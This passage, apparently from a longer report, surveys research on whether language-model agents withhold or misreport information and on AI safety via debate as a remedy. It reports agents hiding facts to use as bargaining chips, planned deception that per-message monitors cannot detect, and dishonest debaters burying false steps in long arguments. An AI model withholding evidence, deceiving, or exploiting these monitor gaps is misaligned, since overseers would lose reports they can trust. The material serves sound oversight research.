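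The firm needs an agent that has access to the server's records and gains when the manager replaces the server. Adding more launch or defect agents would not close the gap. In the drug example, adding an insurer's agent with a bonus of 0.30 for "no drug" would bring the average bonus to 0.10 for each of the three options, so the condition would hold again.

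## Testing language models for withholding before relying on them

If the launch agent and the defect agent both don't mention a server fault, the firm has to find out why. They may have a stake in hiding it, or they may never have thought to mention it. The firm can start by giving the same agents a task in which neither gains by withholding information. A stake can't explain what they omit from that task, so the firm can use those omissions as a baseline for later runs in which the agents do have a stake.

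### Groups that talk without pooling what they know

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus devised a task of this kind, called the hidden profile. The facts everyone in the group knows favour a wrong option, and the facts only one member knows show which option is right. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

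In one task, four agents choose where to shelter. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is almost up to the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, or a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which still has a driveway. No agent gains more from one answer than another, but nobody tells them that their information differs.

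Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67 percent, compared with 98 percent for one agent with all the facts. Task selection partly explains the high single-agent scores. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it solved at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with one agent's share. But this doesn't explain why discussion helped so little. Human groups also struggled, choosing correctly 39 percent of the time after discussion on three of the tasks, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4.1 groups.

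Li and colleagues think agents settle early on the option that the shared facts favour because they don't consider what others might know but haven't said. To find where the groups went wrong, the researchers changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 4 | 17 |
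| Open discussion, with an extra agent summarizing each round | 24 | 71 |
| An exchange of facts, then a decision | 80 | 73 |
| Software posted everything that each agent knew | 93 | 98 |

The agents could use the facts once they saw them, so their main failure was not bringing them up. In the version with an exchange, each agent spends two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. If the agents in the shelter task each stated four of their eight facts at random, each would include its unique fact half the time, and all four would do so only 6 percent of the time. The exchange's success therefore suggests that models can pick out the facts that matter once they have to state some.

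A firm can copy this procedure at little cost, but the gain may be smaller on other tasks, because with open discussion Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 55 percent of the time on the full benchmark, compared with 17 percent on these 18 tasks. Other remedies were less reliable. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised their score on three tasks from 23 to 47 percent. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised it to 49 percent, but the same instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 89 to 31 percent.

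### Ten agents that know who holds what

HiddenBench agents don't know that the others have different facts, but in the game from Yadav and colleagues, a public directory lists who holds each piece of information. The game's ten agents are copies of one model with the same goal, and they hold 100 pieces between them. Sharing is free. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task needs four randomly chosen pieces. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

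A simple program that always asks, answers and submits completes 204 tasks. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that. The last column shows the results when the researchers paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent, a tenth of the revenue from one task.

| Model | Ordinary play | Software makes all requests | Software answers all requests | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
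| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 |

All eight models date from 2025. More capable models did not reliably do better, and o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as the more capable o3.

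Yadav and colleagues use the two automated versions to diagnose the failures. When software answers every request, the result depends only on how well agents ask and submit. They argue that when software makes every request, any shortfall comes from agents not sending what they hold. On this reading, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini can do the work but withhold information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shares readily but is bad at asking.

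### Withholding, or too many requests?

The result for o3-mini doesn't fit that reading well. Its agents reached 50 percent of the maximum when they made their own requests, and they answered 95 percent of the requests they received. If they were inclined to withhold, they should have done so in those runs too.

Automation changed the number of requests as well as who made them. Each round, the software requested every missing piece from every listed holder. That comes to about seven requests per agent in the first round, and the number can grow as unanswered requests are repeated and more agents hold copies. Agents running o3-mini still answered 77 percent of requests, but they submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which they had all four pieces, down from 95 percent, and failing to submit a finished task is not withholding. Agents running GPT-5 mini answered 65 percent of requests,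 up from 45 percent, but completed half as many tasks. The number of requests probably caused much of the drop for both models, though both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with automated requests.

The evidence that o3 withholds information is stronger. In ordinary play, its agents answered only 60 percent of requests. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that agents wrote each turn and found language about withholding or bargaining in 39 percent of o3's notes, including a plan to keep one piece as "a great bargaining chip". They found such language in 0.1 percent of o3-mini's notes, even though its groups completed an average of only 27 tasks in the runs that produced those notes.

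The bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, but it apparently did more than make the agents willing to share. The proportion of requests they answered rose only from 60 to 69 percent, while the proportion of finished tasks they submitted rose from 45 to 77 percent.

The o3 agents may also have seen a stake in withholding that the researchers did not intend. An agent lost nothing directly by sending a piece of information, but if it expected others to demand something in return, it could gain by keeping the piece to trade. Each agent also saw a list of everyone's revenue with its own line marked. When the researchers removed this list, along with public system messages and the agents' earlier notes, output rose by 22 percent for o3 and 49 percent for GPT-5 mini, but fell by 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. A firm that wants a test without conflict should leave out such a list.

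### Silence that message checks miss

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) compares groups with different goals in the same simulated world. The thesis behind it, *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), gives the details. Four GPT-5.4 agents scout four regions and keep a shared settlement supplied with food and water. Each agent sees only what happens in its own region. In each of ten rounds, it writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then acts.

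In one set of 50 games, all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In another, each competed to end with the most resources. The mixed groups had two agents with the survival goal, one competitor, and one whose goal was to visit every region.

| Group | Messages counted as deceptive | Messages per agent per round | Turns with planned deception | Of those, turns with no deceptive message |
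|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | 28.65% | 0.86 | 4.75% | 61% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 0.74 | 10.15% | 85% |
| Competing | 21.65% | 0.41 | 24.65% | 93% |

Software compared each message with a log of what its sender had personally seen, and left out messages it couldn't check. It counted a message as deceptive if it claimed something that wasn't in the log, denied events the sender had seen, or described a large quantity vaguely.

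These rules wrongly flag some honest messages. If one agent tells another that it found gold in the mines, and the second accurately passes this on, the software counts the second agent's message as a fabrication. The rules also miss most omissions. An agent that reports food but leaves out an approaching storm counts as truthful, because the software records an omission only when the sender claims that nothing happened. A launch agent that reported its passed tests but left out the failed one would also count as truthful.

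Agents with a shared goal had the highest rate, although their plans rarely mentioned deceiving anyone. Shi suggests that they filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible claims. In one example with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, an agent reported three units of water in a forest where it had seen none, in the opening round and before it had received any messages. But agents that try to keep everyone informed also have more reason to repeat what they have heard, and the published rates don't separate repeated claims from invented ones. The 28.65 percent rate is therefore weak evidence that a shared goal makes agents dishonest. An appendix to the thesis gives different rates for the same three conditions, with 32.44 percent for a shared goal, 22.37 percent for mixed groups and 17.51 percent for competitors. The shared-goal groups have the highest rate in both lists, but the order of the other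 two is reversed.

When competing agents planned to deceive, they mostly withheld information instead of lying. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, which also read each private plan and judged whether the agent had planned to deceive. Among competitors, it found planned deception in 493 of 2,000 turns. In about 458 of those, the agent sent no deceptive message, but either said nothing or reported only part of what it knew. A monitor that checks messages one by one can't detect this withholding, because no message is false.

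The number of planned silences is less certain. Shi prompted every agent to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and to write down what it would not share, which encourages agents to plan to withhold. The judging model also couldn't see what the agent knew, so if an agent planned to keep its supplies private and then had nothing to report, the judge could count its silence as deception. Even the groups with a shared goal had some conflict, because every agent knew that survivors would be ranked by their personal gold.

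### Private judgements and public answers

An agent may also give up a correct judgement because of what its peers seem to think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model 480 cases from areas such as hiring and financial compliance. Each agent first decided alone whether to proceed, block the case or refer it for review. It then saw comments attributed to its peers, which hinted at a wrong answer without stating a vote, and decided again.

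All nine models did worse after the comments. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 78 to 61 percent correct, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 77 to 29 percent. With neutral comments, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75 percent, so the hints caused most of its drop. Its agents were also wrong 77 percent of the time about what most of the others had privately decided.

The agents had no stake in these cases, and they may have changed their minds instead of hiding their views. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would mislead each other this way. When Gemini 3.5 Flash agents saw the others' earlier private decisions, they returned to 95 percent of the correct answers they had abandoned. This may partly be copying, since most of those decisions were right. The same model's accuracy fell to 65.5 percent when peers openly recommended a wrong answer.

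A firm should therefore record each agent's judgement before the agent sees anyone else's. If the agent's answer after the discussion differs, the discussion may have changed it. To link such changes to a stake, the firm has to show that they are larger or more frequent when the agent has a stake.

### When an honest message carries too little

Even agents that answer honestly can leave the receiver without the information it needs, as in the earlier example of two coins that must differ. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured this loss with language models. One agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew the product's specifications, and the question was whether the order matched the specifications.

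Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the underlying specifications to a model gave it in all 60. Two of the three models, Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the loss came entirely from sharing probabilities instead of specifications.

Agents can also fail to choose the right facts to send. In another test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 error codes and another knew which code mattered. With a tight limit on message length, the Qwen models got 74 of 100 cases right when the table holder had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 right when the other agent named the code first. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 cases, so letting agents ask first didn't help it.

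Receivers can fail too. When Chu and Shen sent the larger Qwen model a complete compressed table of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With more room for reasoning, it answered all 25. Chu and Shen could trace these failures because they recorded which facts arrived and also gave a model all the evidence directly. A tester who saw only the final answers could mistake any of these failures for withholding.

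### How far to trust an agent's written reasoning

An agent's notes can suggest a motive, as o3's did, but what it writes depends heavily on what the tester asks for. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes one-shot games in which models could break a public promise, and a judge rated whether their reasoning showed awareness of deceiving anyone. Shi's thesis reports that, across nine models, most broken promises came with little or no sign of awareness. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes repeated games in which agents wrote a private plan before making an announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, the agents had already planned the deception in more than 90 percent of the cases where they broke an announcement. The games also differed in other ways, including who chose the promise, so the planning step may not account for the whole difference. But a tester reading only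 the reasoning from the one-shot games would have missed most of the broken promises.

Searching for suspicious words creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Shi first searched plans for terms such as "strategic", "private" or "hide", and about 94 percent of the plans this flagged were flagged wrongly. Most of these came before truthful reports. Yadav and colleagues also used a word search, but for more specific terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining chip". They acknowledge that a model's notes may rationalize a choice instead of causing it. *Do Language Models Deceive?*, a study of art auctions, reports deception in 44 percent of competitive interactions, but the models labelled their own tactics.

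If an agent writes a plan to withhold a fact, that is a good reason to test whether it still withholds the fact when its stake changes. If it then shares the fact, the plan and the behaviour are both evidence that it withheld the fact because of its stake. The absence of such a plan is only weak evidence of honesty, especially if nobody asked the agent to write one.

### A test procedure

For the release decision, the firm could proceed as follows.

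1. Prepare cases with known answers. Give each agent some evidence that favours a release and some that counts against it, and log every item that the agent actually opens. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a similar starting point, in which one agent has private information and nobody has a deceptive role.
2. Run the cases with no stakes and no rankings. Give one agent all the evidence as a control, and record every agent's own judgement before the discussion starts.
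3. Repeat the runs and change only the stakes. Then reverse them, so that the launch agent gains from holding the release. If the stake matters, the agent should start to omit the opposite evidence.
4. Compare what each agent reported with what it held, in every channel. Competing agents in Shi's simulation misreported more often in private messages than in public ones. Word counts, which Galanis used for the trading agents, are too crude for this.
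5. Let software ask for the evidence, then let software supply it. The software should make about as many requests as the agents would, to avoid the overload that may have affected o3-mini.
6. Pay a small amount for each relevant item shared, and raise it in steps. This shows how large a payment it takes to outweigh the stake, if the agent responds to stated payments at all.

For step 4, the firm needs a measure that separates the effect of the stake from general brevity. Count the items that an agent held, that the receiver needed, and that never arrived in usable form before the decision. Let $u$ be the share of unfavourable items that the agent omitted in this way and $f$ the share of favourable ones, with a subscript of 1 for runs with a stake and 0 for runs without. The effect of the stake is

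$$W=(u_1-f_1)-(u_0-f_0).$$

Suppose the launch agent omits 12 percent of unfavourable items and 10 percent of favourable ones when it has no stake. With a stake, it omits 40 percent of unfavourable items and 15 percent of favourable ones. Then $W$ is $(40-15)-(12-10)$, or 23 percentage points. If the stake only made the agent write shorter reports, it would omit more of both kinds, and $W$ would stay close to zero.

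The firm also needs enough runs. Suppose each run contains one critical item, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of omitting it without the stake and a 25 percent chance with it. About 100 runs of each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent takes about 700 runs of each.

| What the firm finds | Likely cause | What to try |
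|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence decides wrongly | The task is too hard for the model | A different model |
| That agent decides correctly, but the receiver goes wrong with the same facts | Trouble using the messages | Shorter messages, or questions from the receiver first |
| Agents omit both kinds of evidence, with or without a stake | No procedure for sharing | A required exchange of facts before the decision |
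| Agents omit evidence without a stake and write about trading it | A contest that the firm didn't intend | No rankings, and a small bonus for sharing |
| Agents omit mainly unfavourable evidence, and only with a stake | The stake | Different payments, log checks or an opposing agent |

The results apply to the model, instructions and task the firm tested. In the repeated games in Shi's thesis, Llama 4 Maverick broke 10 percent of its announcements in one game and 99 percent in another. The firm should record the exact model version, date, prompt and reasoning setting, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

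It should also test the mix of models that it plans to use, because separate tests can miss problems that arise when the models interact. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of five Llama agents earned 2.99 points each per round. A single Llama agent among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi attributes this to Llama treating the others' announcements as commitments when Claude did not.

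## What the rules of debate lead AI debaters to reveal

If tests show that the launch agent leaves out bad news when it has a stake, the firm can set the defect agent against it and let the manager judge between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to answer directly. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

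### The case for debate

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question that may have different answers in different settings. Their argument that debaters will be honest needs five premises:

1. When a debater gives a false answer, its opponent can find the flaw. Using two copies of the same model keeps the debaters about equally strong.
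2. The opponent wants to expose the flaw, because the game is zero-sum.
3. The opponent can lead the judge to the flaw in a few statements, each of which narrows the dispute until the judge can check what is left.
4. The judge decides that last point correctly and counts it against the liar's whole case.
5. Training brings the debaters close to their best strategies.

If all five hold, a debater that lies should expect to lose.

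The third premise is less demanding than it looks. Suppose a payment log has about a million lines. The launch agent claims that it contains 300 double charges, while the defect agent has counted 340. The launch agent must say how many of its 300 are in each half of the log. At least one of those figures is too low, and the defect agent picks that half. After 20 steps like this, they disagree about a single line, which the manager can read. Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers. They also prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one agent's solutions is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

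The other premises are harder to guarantee. Human judges may cling to what they already believed. They may also forgive a lie, although under the original proposal a debater caught lying automatically loses. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes that rule but does not use it in its own debates. The first premise matters most for withholding. Two copies of a model are equally capable, but if they have read different files, one may be unable to find a flaw that the other knows about.

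### Which facts come out

If the debaters care only about winning, any fact that hurts one of them helps the other, so they never both want to hide the same fact. In the earlier server example, both agents wanted to hide the fault because it threatened their bonuses. What the judge learns from a debate depends on who knows a fact and whether the judge can check it.

| Who knows the fact | The judge can check it | The judge can't check it |
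|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | The side it helps shows it | One side asserts it and the other can deny it |
| Only the side it helps | That side shows it | That side asserts it, but would do so even if it were false |
| Only the side it hurts | It stays hidden unless the judge treats silence as an admission | It stays hidden, and nothing can disprove a denial |

Both hidden facts in the release case, the double charges and the clean repeat test, belong in the bottom row. They would come out if both agents could read the whole test server.

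Irving and colleagues suggest going further and letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it works. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, but not necessarily easy to refute. They point out that two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. Similarly, the defect agent might see that the launch agent was concealing a failed test and still have no evidence to show the manager.

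### Asking questions and interpreting refusals

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one claims that a certain pixel is green and the other knows that it isn't, the other can win by revealing that pixel. If the other doesn't reveal it, the judge can therefore treat this as an admission that the claim is true. This works because both debaters see the whole photo. If only the debater making the claim could see the pixel, the other's silence would not be evidence that the claim is true.

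The same goes for questions about the stress test. If the test server lists the test, refusing to give the result suggests that it was bad, so the launch agent gains nothing by withholding it.

Now suppose there is no list, and launch agents run the test in only a fraction $q$ of releases. An agent with a failed test can say that it never ran one. If agents show every passed test, the earlier figures for the stress test give this probability of a fault when an agent shows nothing:

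$$\frac{20(1-q)+18q}{100(1-q)+26q}.$$

When half of all agents run the test, this is 30 percent, so the manager ships and the lie succeeds. It reaches 50 percent only when $q$ is about 86 percent, and at that point the manager stops shipping. When $q$ is 90 percent, the manager holds every release without a result, but in 30 percent of those cases the agent did not run the test. Treating silence as an admission is the right policy on average, but it penalizes agents that have nothing to hide.

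*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work at OpenAI in late 2019 that led to cross-examination, and *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, explains how it works. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the software saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy doesn't know what was said after that point. A launch agent that invents a passed test must therefore decide the test's date, machine and result in advance, or its copies may contradict each other. An agent that hides a test by saying "I ran no stress test" gives no details for its copies to contradict. Cross-examination is therefore likely to work better against invented evidence than against hidden evidence, unless something else the agent says depends on the hidden test.

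Barnes and Christiano also tried to stop debaters from using vagueness to withhold information. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The new rules made each side state explicit claims, and the debate then continued on just one of those claims. A debater could still mislead by combining true claims, so the rules also let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. This would help against a launch agent that lists only its passed tests, provided the defect agent knows about the failed one.

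Rewarding debaters only for winning can also distort the probabilities they report. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. A debater that says 99.99 percent will look better than an honest one 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score probabilities with a proper scoring rule and train debaters to maximize their expected score. Under the logarithmic score, the overconfident debater would score about 0.12 bits lower than the honest one on average.

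### When the judge has time for only a few facts

Even when both debaters know all the facts and the judge can check them, the judge may not have time to see them all. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied this problem in *Debates and Decisions*. Applied to the release case, the app has gone through five tests, each equally likely to pass or fail, and the manager wants to ship if at least three passed. Both agents know all five results and can't fake them, but the manager can look at only two. The manager announces in advance which results will win the debate. The table shows how many of the 32 possible combinations of results lead to a wrong verdict under the best rule for each procedure.

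| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The launch agent alone shows two results | 4 |
| Each agent shows one result at the same time | 5 |
| The launch agent shows one result and the defect agent answers with another | 3 |

If the launch agent speaks alone and any two passes are enough to ship, the manager wrongly ships in all 10 cases with exactly two passes. A better rule requires two passes among the first three tests, or passes on both of the last two. The manager then wrongly ships in only four of those 10 cases, and never wrongly holds a release, because any three passes include such a pair.

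When the defect agent can answer, which answers count should depend on what the launch agent showed:

| Launch agent shows a pass on | Defect agent wins by showing a failure on |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | Test 2 |
| Test 2 | Test 3 or 5 |
| Test 3 | Test 4 |
| Test 4 | Test 2 or 5 |
| Test 5 | Test 1 or 4 |

The manager now wrongly ships only when the tests that passed are exactly 1 and 2 or exactly 3 and 4, and wrongly holds only when they are exactly 1, 3 and 5. A failure on test 4 defeats a pass on test 3 but not a pass on test 1, although all five tests matter equally. If any failure counted as an answer, the launch agent would need five passes to win, and the manager would reach the wrong verdict in 15 cases. The rule works because it limits which failures the defect agent can use as an answer. When the defect agent can't produce one of those failures, the manager learns that those tests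 passed without looking at them.

In this model, each agent knows what the other could show. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, ask how much that matters. In their example, a politician hears from two economists about minimum wages. One side has 32 supporting historical examples and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more. Each economist must submit four examples, which the stronger side can choose in 35,960 ways and the weaker side in only 70.

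The politician can exploit this difference with a rule unrelated to wages. The politician ranks all sets of four at random, announces the ranking, and sides with the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. The weaker side wins only if it has the highest-ranked set available, and the chance of that is 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2 percent. The rule works with private information because each economist submits the highest-ranked set they have. Asking for one example instead of four would raise the chance of error to 8 in 40, or 20 percent.

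If the economists know each other's examples, the politician can do better. The politician marks a few sets at random, lets marked sets beat unmarked ones, and tosses a coin in advance for each pair of marked sets to decide which wins. On average, the stronger side has about 160 marked sets, while the weaker side usually has none. If the weaker side does have one, the stronger side can almost certainly find another that beats it, but it has to know which set it needs to beat. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind errs at most 0.0035 percent of the time in this example. They also prove that no rule can make errors fall this fast in every case with private information.

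These rules favor whichever side has more evidence to choose from, which is useful only if that side is usually right. A launch agent with 32 passed tests would easily beat a defect agent with one log of double charges, even though that log should stop the release. The rules are also unwieldy, since a complete table of who wins against whom in this example would have about 65 million rows and as many columns.

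### Whether a reward for winning stops debaters combining what they know

Debaters that know different things might find a better answer together than either could alone. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, models how much they could gain. Let $K$ be the best score that the better-informed model can reach alone, and let $\eta$ measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. Pooling their knowledge raises the score by

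$$\Delta=\sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}-K.$$

With $K=0.8$, the gain is 0.006 when $\eta$ is 0.1 and 0.2 when $\eta$ is 0.6. When both models know the same things, $\eta$ is zero and debate adds nothing to what one model could achieve by criticizing its own answers.

That conclusion depends on the judge scoring every answer perfectly. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for judges who can't do this. If the manager doesn't understand the payment code, a second copy of the launch agent helps by pointing out a fault, even one the first copy already knew about. Young's formula measures how much debate can improve on the best answer one model can find, not how much debate helps a weak judge detect that a model is hiding something.

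Young also argues that too strong a reward for winning can stop debaters from combining what they know. In the model, two debaters speak in turn, and each either contributes its knowledge or holds back. The answer scores $R$ if both contribute, $P$ if both hold back and $S$ if only one contributes. Each debater receives that score, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if it holds back.

Take $R=1$, $P=0.6$ and $S=0.2$. If the first debater holds back, the second does too, because $0.6+\lambda$ is more than 0.2. If the first contributes, the second gets 1 by contributing and $0.2+\lambda$ by holding back, so it contributes as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.8. The first debater can therefore expect 1 if it contributes and $0.6+\lambda$ if it holds back. It contributes only when

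$$\lambda<R-P=0.4.$$

With a bonus of 0.3, both debaters contribute and the answer scores 1. With a bonus of 0.5, the first debater holds back because it prefers a payoff of 1.1 to a payoff of 1. The second would have contributed if the first had, but it also holds back, and the score falls to 0.6.

The arithmetic is right, but Young assumes the bonus for holding back instead of deriving it from the rules of debate. Both debaters can collect the bonus at once, and both gain from a better answer, so the game isn't zero-sum. In a real debate, a debater that holds back a helpful fact makes itself more likely to lose. Young relies on this point in another result, where each side reveals what it knows because withholding would make it lose.

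The rules could still reward holding back. In the original proposal, a debater that switches to a new answer partway through admits defeat. Suppose the launch agent has said "ship" and the defect agent "hold", but the best choice is to ship with automatic payment retries switched off. The agents can work this out only by combining what they know, but whichever one proposes it gives up its opening answer, so both have a reason not to. The firm could have the agents exchange facts before they commit to their answers.

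Weakening the rivalry is riskier. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warn that the debaters might then collude on lies that sound consistent. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) simulates debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Making them care more about truth sometimes leaves the group less accurate.

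### Burying a false step instead of hiding a fact

A debater can also win with a false answer even when its opponent knows all the facts it does. Barnes and Christiano found that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that there are none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake too, and that it can't locate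 that mistake either. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they found similar arguments about physics that were much harder to tell from honest ones.

The dishonest debater looks for a smaller claim that would support its answer. This claim should probably be true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim and repeats the process. After enough steps, it has either reached a true claim or collected several false ones that make the wrong answer easy to defend.

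Honest arguments can be just as long. In one honest argument about physics, debaters had made around 30 claims with less than half the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If one step in a 100-step argument is false and neither debater knows which, a judge who checks 10 steps at random has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for such a search to find a single error, or robust enough to withstand a few errors.

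Hiding a fact and burying a false step in a long argument call for different remedies. If the launch agent hides its stress test, the defect agent can expose it by getting access to the log or asking the right question. But if the launch agent gives a long proof that the payment code is safe, both agents may have read every line and still not know which step is wrong. The launch agent can then honestly say, when asked, that it doesn't know where the error is, so the manager can't treat its answer as an admission.

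### Making the debater that builds the argument locate the error

One way to avoid buried errors is to make debaters write out their whole argument in a form the judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But a complete argument can be extremely long, and debate was supposed to spare the debaters from writing it out.

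*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which debater has to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a human can judge. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of an error, and gains more when the error is larger.

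Suppose the launch agent is the prover and claims that four parts of the payment code are all sound, when one is faulty and neither agent knows which. The defect agent, as estimator, gives each part a 75 percent chance of being sound. If the launch agent picks a part and says this estimate is too low, it gains 25 points three times out of four and loses 75 points the fourth time, so on average its bluff gains nothing. If instead all four parts are sound and the launch agent can show it, it gains 25 points against the same estimates whichever part it picks.

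Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty wins on average under two main assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority, so serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies would not reverse it. In this case, $\rho$ is 4.

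A claim that 100 parts of the code are all sound is much less stable. If every part is sound and the estimator gives each a 99 percent chance of being sound, it is wrong by only one percentage point on each, yet its estimates are consistent with the code being certain to contain a fault. An honest prover gains little by correcting any one estimate. Here $\rho$ is 100, and after three rounds of subdivision the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of $1/\rho^4$, or one in 100 million. When $\rho$ is 4, the guaranteed reward is one in 256.

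An unstable argument therefore tends to lose even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, since the estimator can still defeat unstable false arguments. For the release decision, this means the launch agent should look for overlapping evidence, such as several tests that would each catch the same fault, instead of a proof in which every step has to be right. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

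The estimator also has to run with a practical amount of computation. In the proof, the computation it needs grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim the prover makes in a round, so the prover has to split its argument into rounds of a few claims each. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists for any given prover, but a firm still has to find out whether training produces one.

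The protocol also gives both debaters the same input. The defect agent can allow for a fault somewhere in code it has read, but the proof doesn't cover a stress test that only the launch agent has seen.

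## What experiments show about debate as a way to bring out evidence

Most experiments on debate also give both debaters the same material. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the standard design, in which two debaters read a text and argue for opposing answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the debate. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer before the judge. In the release case, the manager in a consultancy would question the launch agent about a test server the manager can't read. Debate would add a defect agent that has read the same server. Such experiments can show whether a well-informed opponent brings out what one agent hides, but not what happens when the opponent doesn't know the hidden information.

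### Judges who could not read the story

The 2023 study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used people as debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. They argued about science-fiction stories the judge had not read, and could show the judge short quotes from them. In the consultancies used for comparison, a single expert defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies.

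In 52 percent of the mistaken verdicts under consultancy, about 13 of 25, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Yet consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, averaging 402 characters of new quotes per round compared with 362. A consultant can quote a lot and still hide the passage that matters, so a manager can't assume that an agent who hands over many logs is being open.

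Giving the opponent the same story did not always fix this. In 46 percent of the mistaken verdicts in debates, the honest side left out important evidence it could have quoted. It had every reason to show that evidence, so these omissions were failures of skill.

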